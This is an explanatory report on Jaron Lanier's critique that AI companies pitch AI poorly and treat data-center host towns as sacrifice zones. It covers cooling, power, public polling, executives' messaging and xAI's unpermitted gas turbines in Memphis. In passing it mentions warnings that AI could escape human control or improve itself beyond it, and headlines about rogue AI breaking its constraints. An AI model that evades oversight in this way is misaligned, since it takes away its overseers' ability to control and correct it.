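# Jaron Lanier on AI's Sales Pitch and Data Center "Sacrifice Zones"

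## What Jaron Lanier said, and what a sacrifice zone is

Jaron Lanier is an American computer scientist and writer who helped start the virtual reality industry in the 1980s and later became a well-known critic of the technology business while working in it. In November 2026 he said that Silicon Valley is sabotaging itself by pitching artificial intelligence (AI) poorly and by treating the areas designated for data centers, the buildings full of computers that run AI, as sacrifice zones. A sacrifice zone is a place whose residents bear lasting environmental or social harm for benefits that go mostly to people elsewhere.

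Neither the full wording of the remark nor any reasoning behind it is available. At about the same time, Lanier gave an interview to Danny Fortson, the US West Coast correspondent of The Sunday Times, for the Times Tech podcast episode *Jaron Lanier on Silicon Valley's new gods and AI addiction*. According to the episode's description, Lanier thinks that AI companies are repeating the mistakes of social media and that the industry is wrong to treat chatbots as a new species, and he doubts the promise of AI-powered abundance. On November 2 the Taiwanese news service 商傳媒 ran the same points in *傑倫·拉尼爾警告：矽谷AI恐陷成癮危機 重蹈社群媒體舊路* (2026), a title that warns of an addiction crisis in Silicon Valley. The article also covers subjects from neighboring podcast episodes, including a robotics start-up and Elon Musk's offer of a SpaceX share to every American child, so it probably draws on the podcast's own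 page and not on a second interview. Neither the description nor the article mentions Lanier discussing data centers. The remark may come from the podcast interview or from another conversation, and treating his doubts about abundance as the reasons behind it would be a guess.

His career explains why the remark drew notice. The Creative Process, an interview series, credits him with coining the term "virtual reality", and VPL Research, which he founded in the 1980s, sold some of the first virtual reality headsets and gloves. He then turned to the internet's effects on its users, arguing in *Ten Arguments for Deleting Your Social Media Accounts Right Now* (2018) that platforms funded by advertising make money by changing how people behave. Lanier has worked at Microsoft since 2006, according to UnHerd's introduction to an interview with him. His title there is Prime Unifying Scientist, in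 the office of the chief technology officer.

Lanier does not speak for Microsoft, his employer. In a 2018 interview with the journalist Noah Kulwin, which ZNetwork republished, he interrupted before the first question to say that he was "not representing Microsoft at all" and that his agreement with the company leaves him free to criticize it. Microsoft builds so many data centers that the environmental group Stand.earth campaigns against the buildout in *Microsoft, Your Data Center Buildout Ran Into a Problem*. Lanier's complaint about how Silicon Valley treats the places where it builds therefore applies to Microsoft too, whether or not he had it in mind. The complaint is still one person's judgment, and his post as a scientist at Microsoft does not mean he has seen how the company chooses its sites.

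Lanier made the first half of the complaint before the AI boom. Kulwin began that 2018 interview by reminding him that, a few months earlier, he had told the columnist Maureen Dowd it was scary and awful how out of touch people in Silicon Valley had become. The second half, about land and the people who live on it, is new in 2026, and judging it requires knowing what a data center takes from its surroundings.

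### What a data center is and needs

A data center is a building or campus of computers and the power and cooling equipment that keeps them running. Companies have used them for decades to store email, serve websites and process payments. AI data centers differ mainly in density. Training a large AI model, or using one to answer millions of users' questions, takes many thousands of specialized chips running at once, packed close together so data can pass between them quickly. One cabinet of recent AI chips, about the size of a large refrigerator, can draw as much power as a hundred homes. The industry uses the word "hyperscale" for the largest data centers, which a few big technology companies build or rent.

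Engineers give the size of a data center in megawatts, a unit of power. The average American home draws about 1.2 kilowatts over the year, so a steady megawatt covers roughly 800 homes, and a 100-megawatt data center uses as much electricity as the homes of a fair-sized city. Recent proposals are much larger. The Stratos Project in Utah would have some 60 buildings on 40,000 acres and need an estimated 9,000 megawatts, according to Harvard Design Magazine's *Minimum Viable Project Architecture*. The site would be nearly three times the land area of Manhattan, and it would use as much power as about seven million average homes, several times as many as Utah has.

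Supplying a site of even 100 megawatts usually requires a new substation, and often new transmission lines and power plants. If the data center does not cover the full cost, the utility recovers the rest from its other customers. Connecting to the grid can also take years, so developers sometimes generate their own power on the site, generally by burning natural gas. Neighbors then live next to a power station as well as a data center.

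Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, which cooling equipment has to carry away. One common method is to evaporate water, which removes about 2.4 megajoules of heat per liter. A megawatt is a megajoule per second, so a 100-megawatt data center that shed all its heat this way would evaporate about 42 liters a second, or 3.6 million liters (some 950,000 US gallons) a day, about what 3,000 American homes use. Few sites use that much all year, because operators can use outside air in cool weather. They can also install closed loops that recirculate the same water and release the heat through fans and chillers. These systems use very little water on site but more electricity, so a company that promises to save water may be adding to its demand on the grid.

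Where the water comes from matters more than the amount, because drawing a million gallons a day strains a desert aquifer far more than a large river. At a Harvard event in March 2026, an account of which Harvard Design Magazine published, the architect Marina Otero Verzier described her work with the community of Quilicura, on the edge of Santiago in Chile. Data centers there, including one that Google built, have drawn cooling water from the local wetlands, and she said this has affected the whole ecosystem.

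Data centers also need power when the grid fails. Batteries supply it for the first seconds or minutes, and then backup generators take over, most of which burn diesel. A typical large generator supplies two or three megawatts, so a 100-megawatt site may keep forty or more outside the buildings. Operators run them regularly to make sure they will start. The exhaust contains nitrogen oxides and soot. The engines are loud, but the cooling fans make noise day and night.

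Developers prefer to build all this on flat, cheap land near transmission lines and fiber-optic cable. Much of the suitable land in the United States is farmland or the outer edge of a suburb, where existing rules do not allow an industrial building of this size. The developer then asks the local government to rezone the land, which means changing what may be built on it. So a county board or city council, often with part-time members and a small staff, ends up negotiating with some of the richest companies in the world.

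In return, the host community (the people who live near the data center and the local government that taxes and regulates it) gets a few years of construction work, a small number of permanent jobs and, unless the state or county has waived it, tax revenue. That revenue can be very large, since a county may tax the computers as well as the buildings. The computing serves customers anywhere in the world, and the profit goes to shareholders. A resident who uses a chatbot benefits from it no more than a user who lives far from any data center.

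### Where the term comes from

The term "sacrifice zone" comes from mining and energy, which have a long history of harming the places where they operate while benefiting people elsewhere. In the early 1970s, American energy companies were turning to coal that lay close to the surface under dry rangeland in the western states. Strip mining would remove the soil and vegetation. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences studied whether such land could recover and published its findings in *Rehabilitation Potential of Western Coal Lands* (1974). It judged that mining companies could usually restore land that received ten inches or more of rain a year if they reshaped and replanted it properly. Drier land might take decades or even centuries to recover naturally. One option for drier land was to mine the coal and abandon what was left, which the committee called a "National Sacrifice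 Area".

The committee was writing about soil and rainfall, and its phrase made it explicit that the country would give up the land in exchange for the coal. But people lived on or near that land, many of them ranchers and Native Americans, and some of them began using the phrase as an accusation. In 1980, Russell Means, an Oglala Lakota activist, told a gathering in the Black Hills of South Dakota that the people of the Pine Ridge Reservation were living in what white society had designated a national sacrifice area. He used the phrase to mean that others had decided to sacrifice a people.

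Steve Lerner applied the term to towns and cities in *Sacrifice Zones: The Front Lines of Toxic Chemical Exposure in the United States* (2010). He traces it instead to the Cold War, when government officials used it for land contaminated by nuclear weapons production. His book follows twelve communities that fought nearby polluters. In Port Arthur, Texas, people in public housing lived beside refineries and chemical plants. In Greenpoint, Brooklyn, an enormous oil spill had spread beneath the neighborhood. Most of the places in the book are poor, and in many of them most residents belong to a racial minority. They became sacrifice zones through many separate decisions about where to put a plant, what to permit and which rules to enforce, without any official designating them as such. Lerner argued that regulators should do more to protect their residents.

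The term entered the work of the United Nations in 2022, when David Boyd devoted much of a report on toxic pollution to sacrifice zones around the world. Boyd was then the UN special rapporteur on human rights and the environment, an independent expert who reports to the Human Rights Council. His cases include smelters, mines, refineries and coal-fired power stations. Under his strict definition, the residents of a sacrifice zone suffer devastating damage to their physical and mental health, and violations of their human rights, because they live in heavily contaminated places. He adds that others treat these people as disposable and exclude them from decisions that affect them.

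### A test with three parts

These uses differ in how severe the harm must be and whether anyone must have intended it. But they share three features that can be used to test whether a data center creates a sacrifice zone. The harm is concentrated on the people who live nearby, the benefits go mostly to people elsewhere, and the residents have little say in the decision.

The harm in a sacrifice zone has to be concentrated, which is a stricter condition than it may look. Exhaust, fan noise and a falling water table affect the people closest to the site and hardly anyone else. But when a utility raises its rates to pay for new power lines, all its customers pay more, and they may be spread over most of a state. Higher bills can be a good reason to oppose data centers, but they are weak evidence that a particular place has become a sacrifice zone. The harm also has to last. An emptied aquifer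 would meet this condition and an abandoned campus might, but a year of construction traffic would not. The discussion at Harvard turned to what will happen to the "powered shells" the industry may leave behind, which are buildings with an electrical supply but no computers of their own.

Data centers differ most from the older cases in the benefits they bring to the people nearby. A strip mine on dry rangeland might leave its neighbors with very little once the coal had gone. A county with many data centers may be able to pay for schools and cut property taxes. Tax revenue on that scale counts against the label, even if the companies like to mention it. But if the revenue goes to the whole county while the noise stays in one subdivision, the subdivision may meet the condition even though the county does not.

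Residents' say is the hardest of the three to measure. Nearly every data center goes through a public process, but a hearing is weak evidence of consent if the company's name, water use and power demand stay secret until after the vote. Better evidence includes what residents knew and when, whether their representatives could refuse, and what happened when they tried. A town with no other prospects may also agree to terms that a rich suburb would reject. That is a real choice, and residents may resent outsiders who call it anything else, but such choices are also part of how the communities Lerner described ended up in their situation.

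This third condition is much of what separates a sacrifice zone from an ordinary nuisance. Airports, landfills and sewage plants all burden their neighbors for the good of a wider public, and every modern society has them. The usual justification is that someone accountable weighed the burdens, the neighbors had a hearing that could have changed the outcome, and they received some compensation. The word "sacrifice" fits better when those things are missing.

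The term is arguably too strong for a data center whose only harm is noise or an ugly view. Few data centers would come near Boyd's standard, and using the same phrase for them and for a lead smelter risks making light of the smelter. The term is much easier to defend where a site runs its own gas turbines beside homes that already had bad air, because that is the same kind of harm as in Lerner's book. The label has to be judged separately for each place, since a place may meet one or two of the conditions and fail another.

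### What can be checked

Lanier's remark contains several claims, and some could be true while others are false. The pitch might be bad even if host communities benefit from data centers. Data centers might also harm those communities without the industry losing anything as a result.

The claim that companies pitch AI poorly could mean that what they say about it is false, or only that it puts people off. Opinion surveys can show whether a pitch puts people off, but not whether it is false, since a false pitch may be popular. Lanier has argued that the industry misdescribes its product. Brown University's *In visit to Brown, Jaron Lanier says people are thinking about AI all wrong* (2026) reports on an April lecture in which he said that most people, especially those building AI in Silicon Valley, have the wrong idea of what it is. It is unknown whether he had this in mind in November.

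Saying that companies treat certain places as sacrifice zones suggests that they regard those places as expendable. Attitudes are harder to document than conduct, and the three-part test covers only conduct and its results. The test can be used to show that a company put turbines next to a neighborhood without asking the people who lived there, but not that anyone at the company thought of them as expendable, though the difference may not matter much to the residents.

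"Sabotage" would be the wrong word if the industry itself weren't also being damaged, and there is plenty of evidence of resistance. In a May 2026 Gallup survey cited by the technology newsletter Platformer, 71% of Americans were somewhat or strongly opposed to a data center in their area, against 53% for a nuclear power plant. People tend to oppose any large construction near their homes, and the nuclear figure gives some idea of how much opposition to expect on those grounds alone. Platformer also cites Data Center Watch, which tracks such disputes and found that opposition delayed or blocked at least 75 US projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, and that the number of organized groups against data centers doubled to 833, in 49 states.

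The $130 billion is the total value of the projects, not the amount the companies have lost. A six-month delay costs a project's owner something, but far less than a cancellation, and a company that fails to build in one county may build in the next. The figures show that resistance has become expensive enough to matter, but they don't establish how expensive it is or what caused it.

Both of Lanier's points concern the cause of the backlash against data centers. Manish Bapna's *Reforming Data Centers and AI for People and Planet* similarly describes the backlash as a problem with two tiers: frustration with how companies build data centers, and growing distrust of what the data centers are for. He thinks the two must be tackled together. If he is right, building more considerately will not be enough for people who dislike AI, and presenting AI more attractively will not help neighbors who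 can't sleep because of the fans. But high electricity bills or a general dislike of billionaires could produce much of the same opposition, regardless of what a company said about AI or did at a particular site.

"Sabotaging itself" also implies that the companies could have acted differently and would have done better if they had. This can be partly tested, because they have behaved differently in different places. Suppose the projects that disclosed their plans early, covered their own costs and kept the neighbors' air clean met as much opposition as those that did none of this. Bad conduct would then explain little of the industry's trouble, and Lanier's diagnosis would be in doubt even if everything he said about the places themselves were true.

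## How AI companies have presented AI to the public

AI executives have told the public four main things about AI: it may replace much human work, it may endanger humanity, it will bring abundance, and the United States must build it before China does. Often the same executive has said several of these things. Most of these statements concern AI in general, but people remember them, and may hear them differently, when a company wants to build a data center nearby.

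### Four messages

The warning about work is probably the best known. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Retellings often omit "entry-level". For example, Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, gives the figure as half of white-collar jobs.

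Even the narrower version offers a data center's neighbors very little. The building will employ few people once construction ends, and if Amodei is right, its computers will do work that the neighbors' children might have done. People who don't work in offices worry too. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he could picture self-driving trucks running on Interstate 35 around the clock. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that his main concern about AI is job losses, including his own.

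The most prominent warning of danger came in May 2023, when Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares the risk to pandemics and nuclear war. An AI that escaped human control would be no worse for people next door to a data center than for people a thousand miles away, so the warning doesn't show that a place is a sacrifice zone. But it gives residents a reason to object to a data center. A county board can limit noise but has no power over how a company trains its models, so residents who believe the warning may conclude that their only option is to refuse the building.

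Altman has also promised abundance, writing in a Financial Times op-ed around the start of July 2026 that AI would "deliver abundance on a scale the world has never known before". Platformer's *Why the tech industry can't keep up with the AI backlash* quotes the line and imagines the public responding to his talk of sharing AI's benefits with "what benefits?" Part of the problem for a host community is that a data center's fans start running long before anyone finds the cures. The promise also gives no reason to build in a particular town, because a cure would reach people living nearby no sooner than anyone else.

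The argument about China does concern construction. In July 2024 Altman wrote in The Washington Post that either the United States and its allies or authoritarian governments would shape the future of AI, and he called for many more data centers and power plants. His argument comes closest to the reasoning behind the "National Sacrifice Area" of 1974. Residents may accept it, as many towns accept military bases. But a company that treats local delays as a national weakness will have trouble persuading them that they are free to refuse.

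These messages are also hard to reconcile. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, has written that he can't understand why anyone who expects AI to eliminate most jobs would rush to build it. The usual answer is that someone less careful, often China, would build it otherwise. That answer may be sound, but a company that gives it is asking residents to accept a risk on the grounds that another company or country would be worse.

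### The change of message in August 2026

Meta was early to adopt a more optimistic tone. On July 23, 2026, it began a campaign with a video whose narrator says "call us optimists, call us dreamers", according to Axios' *Mark Zuckerberg launches AI optimism campaign* (2026). On August 10, Meta published *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of about 6,500 words in which Zuckerberg says it is surprising that so much of what AI developers say is "so filled with doom". He promises everyone a personal agent, a program that works for its owner at all hours, and predicts that AI will increase employment over time.

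Lanier's argument about jobs starts from the claim that computing power will always be limited, so using it for one purpose means not using it for another. If AI can invent very valuable things, he argues, companies will gain more by using their computing power for invention than for automating work that people already do. Economists use similar reasoning to explain why a country can gain from importing goods that it could make more efficiently itself. But the conclusion depends on computing power staying scarce, and companies are building data centers to make it less scarce. With enough data centers, they could use AI for both invention and automation.

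Zuckerberg also gives communities a local reason to accept data centers, beyond the general promise of abundance. He proposes "community compacts" covering local jobs, money for schools and public services, energy prices and the environment. His example is Richland Parish, Louisiana, where Meta is building a large data center. He says teachers there received a $50,000 bonus this year because of the extra tax revenue.

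Amodei took a different position five days later. According to Fortune (2026), the investor Gavin Baker had accused him of turning the public against AI with his warnings. In a post on X, excerpted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Amodei agreed that the public has a negative view of AI but denied that warnings were the main cause. He called the problem "fundamentally a crisis of trust" that goes back decades. He wrote that a glitzy marketing campaign would not solve it because most people now think it deceptive to say that AI will cure cancer, and that "the thing that will work is actually curing cancer." He accepted that AI companies, including his own, had not yet delivered on their big promises.

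Ma notes that by the time Amodei was defending his honesty about risk, he had begun to describe AI as multiplying what workers produce instead of destroying their jobs, and that Altman had made a similar shift. Their companies were both preparing to sell shares to the public.

Republicans were also urging the top AI companies to improve the image of data centers, Farrell (2026) reported on August 20 in *GOP urges top AI firms to do something about the toxic image*. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that AI chief executives said they could not find a compelling message that would shift opinion fast enough. Alexis Ohanian, a cofounder of Reddit, said publicly that "we gotta figure out a new narrative on this data center thing".

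By the end of August, there were at least two new narratives about data centers. President Trump wrote on August 31 that communities should refuse them only if they wanted to end up "backwards and poor". Baker published a six-part case for data centers, which Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, helped spread. According to *Let data reign* (Basu, 2026), Baker argued that companies can use less fresh water through closed loops and recycled water, and that governments should require such systems at new sites. He said that special electricity rates could protect other customers, that batteries and renewable energy could join natural gas in meeting demand, and that the buildout was creating work for electricians, plumbers and welders. He also pointed to property taxes, citing Quincy, Washington, where data centers make up more than half of the local tax base. An advocacy group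 called Build American AI had $50 million to defend data centers in key states, starting with Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin.

Baker's case is the most useful of these to someone deciding how to vote on a rezoning, because a resident can check each point against a particular proposal. But Baker discusses only the buildings, and doesn't address whether what happens inside them is good for anyone, which is half of the problem as Bapna describes it.

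Critics responded badly to the optimism. The education writer Sam Illingworth (2026), in *Meta Says The Future of AI Is For Everyone (It Isn't)*, counted thirty-seven uses of "everyone" in Zuckerberg's essay and no citations. Others objected to who was making the argument. The Week's *Meta* collects several of these responses, including one from the Bloomberg columnist Dave Lee, who told readers not to "buy it" and said that Meta favors widely shared AI only because it failed to build a competitive closed model. Russell Brandom of TechCrunch thought that such essays don't help the industry, since the harm done by Facebook is a central reason for the present anxiety. On this view, who is speaking matters more than what they say, which is close to what Amodei had said about trust.

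In November, after voters in many places had backed restrictions on data centers, OpenAI began calling them "compute campuses" and offered money for school lunches, parks and first responders. Some policymakers and consumer advocates saw the new name as a gimmick. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told Curi that the company chose the name to "provoke that conversation" (*Tech giants turn to cash, concessions for AI rebrand*, 2026).

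In the autumn, the news carried claims that AI meant free school lunches, but also continued warnings that it might soon be beyond control. In September, leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, according to Ortutay and Sanders. Dellinger (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Denies Wanting to Surrender Human Free Will to AI* that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wrote in late November that the industry was crossing a threshold and that work on safety "is the only thing that matters".

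### What the polls measure

In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, 64% of American adults said AI development in the country was too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Only about half said so of technological innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China, the priority behind the argument for building AI first. The center's polls usually survey slightly more than 1,000 adults and have a margin of error of about four percentage points.

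The headline result was not new. In February 2026, Pew Research Center had found that 63% of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% at about the right pace and 2% too slowly, while 16% were unsure (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). The opinion is common in both parties. In a YouGov (2026) poll for The Economist from May 29 to June 1, 71% of Democrats, 59% of independents and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly.

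Pew also has the best long-running survey series, which asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults between June 22 and 28, 2026, and found that 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% felt both equally, with a margin of error of 1.8 points. A year earlier the figures were 50%, 10% and 38%, a difference small enough to be chance.

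The larger change came earlier, when the share who were more concerned jumped from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. It had been 37% in 2021, and it has barely moved since the jump. ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022 and the sentence about extinction in May 2023, so the warnings could have frightened people, or people could have grown uneasy on their own after trying ChatGPT or seeing others use it.

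Opposition to nearby data centers has risen sharply during years when general concern about AI stayed level. Gallup put opposition at 71% in May 2026. In August the Annenberg Public Policy Center reported a sharp rise, to 61%, including 54% of Republicans, and a survey by the climate news site Heatmap put it at 75%. The three organizations asked in different ways, so the gap between Gallup and Annenberg doesn't mean that opposition fell over the summer. The industry's general message is hard to blame for a rise in opposition to data centers without a similar rise in concern about AI. Something more local, such as electricity bills or the number of new proposals, must account for much of the rise.

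General opinion about AI could still have made people more willing to object once a data center was proposed. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, in which most Americans said AI was bad for society and most opposed building more data centers. These results don't prove that one attitude caused the other.

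These surveys show that opinion is poor, but they don't test whether a better pitch would improve it. A proper test would randomly assign people to read Zuckerberg's essay, Amodei's warnings, Baker's six points or nothing, and then ask everyone about the same proposed data center. There appears to be no published experiment of this kind, though companies may have run their own. The executives' complaint that they can't find a message that works quickly enough would be consistent with disappointing results, but it may reflect only their impressions.

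Comparing polls from before and after the August campaign provides a rough substitute. If the campaign's optimism had worked, attitudes might have softened by autumn, but AP-NORC's September figure is almost the same as Pew's from February. This is weak evidence that the campaign failed, because the two organizations worded their questions differently and the campaign had been running for only weeks. It was also competing with an election in which candidates attacked data centers, and with new warnings from people inside AI companies.

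### Why people are hostile

Many people in and around the industry believe it has simply explained itself badly. In *AI Companies Must Defend Themselves Against Backlash*, published in the conservative Daily Signal, Miller (2026) asks why companies aren't doing anything to explain their role to the public. Baker blames Anthropic's Dario Amodei for frightening people. In *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, Gioino (2026) says airlines discovered that talking about safety makes passengers think of crashes, so a company that names a fear about itself can do worse than one that keeps quiet.

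The comparison with airlines is limited because they could stop talking about safety once flying had become very safe, regulators were overseeing it, and passengers could rely on a long record. People who worry about AI have no such record, and Amodei argues that they would notice if companies ignored risks they "instinctively understand are real". In March 2026, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that Americans were using AI more while their views of it grew worse, and that seven in ten expected it to reduce the number of jobs. If people disliked AI because nobody had told them what it was good for, their opinion should improve as they use it.

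Other data slightly support the communicators' view. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 and found that 47% of light users and 34% of heavy users had negative views of AI. Heavy users may be less negative because they have learned what AI can do for them, or they may use it heavily because they already liked it. Even among heavy users, only 23% had positive views.

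Brian Merchant, a journalist who has written a history of the Luddites, thinks that people understand the industry well enough and object to what it is doing. In *With the backlash to data centers, Flock and AI glasses*, Merchant (2026) recalls that after a series of protests in the spring, some in the industry regretted their lack of positive messages. He doubts that better messages would have mattered much, because people are also angry about products marketed quite differently from chatbots, including Meta's camera-equipped glasses and the street surveillance cameras sold by the company Flock. In one case, a grand jury refused to indict a man who had been recorded on camera destroying Flock equipment.

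The industry's real effects also support Merchant, because no sales pitch would remove them. Platformer lists higher electricity bills, tax breaks, greenhouse gas emissions and vibrations that keep people awake, and notes that AI companies' demand for memory chips has raised the price of computers and game consoles. But Platformer also says that critics have often overstated how much water data centers use. People who oppose a project because of a false figure have not understood it in the way Merchant suggests, and a company might win some of them over by publishing the correct figure, if they believed it.

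In a CNBC and Generation Lab survey, more than three in four Americans aged 18 to 34 did not trust Amodei to act responsibly with AI, and about 70% distrusted Altman and Zuckerberg, according to The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026). Young people distrust both Amodei, who is known for his warnings, and Zuckerberg, who is known for his optimism. This fits Amodei's own explanation and suggests that AI companies would achieve little by changing their message without changing their conduct.

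Richard Seymour, a Northern Irish writer on politics and the internet, argues that warnings of extinction are a sales pitch. Many critics make this charge, reasoning that a product capable of ending the world would seem extremely powerful and therefore worth a great deal of money. The warning also makes the company that gives it look good, since it implies that only careful experts should build such a product. Wilkins (2026), in *Panicking Tech Execs Try to Pivot Message on AI Data Centers*, says that companies meant their talk of apocalypse to win over investors and scare everybody else into giving up the power to regulate.

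If that is right, the companies' pitch worked on investors, its intended audience, but also reached people who live near data centers. That would help explain how the industry could raise enormous sums of money while becoming so unpopular. But if predicting catastrophe impressed investors, the companies would have reason to do more of it in the months before a share sale, and those are the months when Amodei and Altman toned down their warnings about jobs. This doesn't refute Seymour, because job losses are a different subject from extinction, but it suggests that alarming people can be bad for business.

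Many people who warn that AI is dangerous say they mean it. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of researching AI there and at OpenAI, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "This is not a marketing stunt," he added. Solnit (2026), in *Yes They Want to Kill Us*, quotes his statement and notes that some people suggested it was a stunt anyway. Coxon also said that executives use milder words with the press than in private, whereas a sales pitch would require stronger words in public. He is unlikely to have been promoting his employers by resigning and accusing them of recklessness.

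Older evidence suggests that some warnings about AI are sincere. Altman wrote in February 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI and when he had no AI model to sell, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research made much of modern AI possible, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the danger. The sincerity of executives with a company to run is harder to judge. Dellinger considers two explanations for the November warnings. The people giving them may really believe that AI is about to start improving itself beyond human control, or Anthropic's rivals may want to make investors nervous because Anthropic went public before they could.

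The same person may sincerely fear a technology and also notice that saying so attracts money, recruits and the attention of governments. Sincerity matters a good deal in deciding whether the warnings deserve to be taken seriously. It matters much less to their effect on public opinion, since a resident who hears that AI may kill everyone has the same reason to worry whatever the speaker's motives. Sincerity also affects what "pitching AI poorly" could mean, because an executive who believes the danger is real can't honestly correct the pitch by leaving the danger out.

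### Lanier's description of AI

Lanier thinks the AI industry is wrong about what it has made, so his view differs from that of people who want the industry to sound more cheerful. He set out his view in "There Is No A.I.", a New Yorker essay that his website dates to April 20, 2023. He argues that people should think of AI as a tool, not a creature, because mythologizing it makes them more likely to operate it badly. Goforth's *Think of AI as a tool* reproduces a passage in which he calls AI "an innovative form of social collaboration". He described GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, as something like a version of Wikipedia that held much more data and used statistics to mash it together.

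Lanier has illustrated the idea in more detail with the example of asking an image generator for a watercolor of a cat using a parachute while playing a mandolin. The generator relies on classifiers, programs that have learned to recognize particular things from large numbers of images. In Lanier's simplified account, it makes random attempts at a picture until the classifiers recognize a cat, a parachute, a mandolin and a watercolor all at once. This can solve a problem that no artist had ever faced, such as how a parachute would fit on a cat. Lanier admires this, but because every classifier learned from pictures that people made, he describes the result, in a text that USC Annenberg published, as "a new kind of collaboration" in which the model finds hidden correspondences in what people did.

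He was still making the argument in May 2026, in an episode of the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson's podcast *StarTalk* titled "There Is No AI Really (It's Just People)". Pangambam S (2026) published a transcript. They also discussed other ways of running the technology business, including data dignity, Lanier's proposal that people be credited and paid for data that contributes to an AI system's output. The proposal follows naturally from his description of AI. If a model is a collaboration rather than a new creature, the other contributors may be owed part of the value of what it makes, which its owner could otherwise claim in full.

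Suleyman, Lanier's colleague at Microsoft, told a TED audience in April 2024 that AI was best understood as something like a new digital species. Lanier accepts that people could use the technology to do terrible damage, but he objects to such language because, as he told UnHerd, treating AI as an alien intelligence leaves fewer ways of dealing with it. A town that thinks of AI as a product of human work can ask who made it, who profits and who is responsible when it goes wrong, instead of only wondering whether a rival species will be friendly.

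The comparison with Wikipedia has become harder to defend since 2023. GPT-4 mostly answered questions, while AI systems in 2026 carry out long tasks without supervision, and in August The Week referred to headlines about rogue AI breaking its constraints. Lanier can reply that people wrote the data, built the systems and decided what to connect them to. That is a good argument about responsibility, even if the systems are complex, but it is less reassuring to anyone who fears what the systems may do next.

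Lanier's account has some advantages over the pitches the companies have tried. He credits people with having made AI and doesn't tell them that it is coming to replace them. It is unknown whether the public would find his pitch more attractive, because pollsters don't seem to have asked. It would also do little specifically for people who live beside a data center. They contributed to AI about as much as people elsewhere did, so any payment for their data would be about the same as everyone else's and would not compensate them for the noise or the exhaust.

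## xAI in Memphis: gas turbines and air pollution

The neighbors of xAI's data centers in Memphis, Tennessee, live with noise and exhaust. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok. SpaceX, his rocket company, bought it in 2026 and now calls it SpaceXAI. xAI got both Memphis data centers, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, running quickly by bringing in its own natural gas turbines, dozens of which it ran without air permits.

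### From a disused factory to Mississippi

In the spring of 2024, xAI began turning a disused Electrolux appliance factory in southwest Memphis into a data center called Colossus 1. The building was already standing, and xAI says it got the data center running in 122 days. The factory's old grid connection could supply only a small part of the electricity the chips needed, and the local utility had to build substations before it could deliver the rest. Instead of waiting, xAI parked gas turbines outside. A gas turbine works like a jet engine that turns a generator. Many come on trailers, so a company can rent them and have them producing power within weeks.

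Waiting for the grid is expensive. In *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*, Gaffney cites an estimate by the energy-data firm Cleanview that an AI data center can bring in $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, a 100-megawatt site would give up at least $1 billion by waiting a year.

According to Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*, the Southern Environmental Law Center released thermal images in April 2025 showing that xAI had been operating more than 30 turbines at Colossus 1 without a permit. County officials said the turbines didn't need one. In June the NAACP gave notice that it intended to sue, and in July the county issued a permit for 15 turbines. Its strict terms included a limit on nitrogen oxides that only turbines with the best controls can meet. But by then xAI had been running turbines there for about a year.

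For Colossus 2, xAI put the computers in the Whitehaven neighborhood of Memphis and the power plant about 1.5 kilometers away in Southaven, Mississippi. The first turbines arrived there in August 2025, a month after the county's permit, though it is unknown whether the county's terms influenced the choice of site. The NAACP counted 27 turbines installed by the end of the year. On July 14, 2026, Reuters' *Pollution from Musk’s unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* (2026) put the number at 59, citing communications between xAI and regulators. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* that this was twice the company's own figure. State records showed 69 turbines by the end of July, with a capacity of about 1,775 megawatts, which Gaffney says could power more than 1.4 million homes.

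xAI does plan to replace these turbines. In March 2026 Mississippi issued a permit for a permanent power plant on the same site, with 41 turbines and modern pollution controls. Construction has run late, so the temporary turbines have stayed.

### Why the word "temporary" mattered

The Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, requires a company to get a permit before it builds a large stationary source of pollution, such as a power plant. The regulator decides which pollution controls the plant needs, and the public can comment before it starts running. Movable engines come under other rules, because otherwise a bulldozer would need a new permit at every building site. A portable engine generally stays under those rules, as a "nonroad" or mobile source, if it spends less than 12 months in one place. Whether xAI needed a permit before the first turbine arrived therefore depended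 on whether its turbines counted as a power plant or as movable engines.

Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, reports that Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI in July 2025 that the company's turbines were mobile because each sat on a trailer, and temporary because each would stay less than a year. This reasoning is weak because it applies to each turbine separately. New turbines can keep arriving as earlier ones reach their deadlines, so the neighbors live beside a power plant the whole time.

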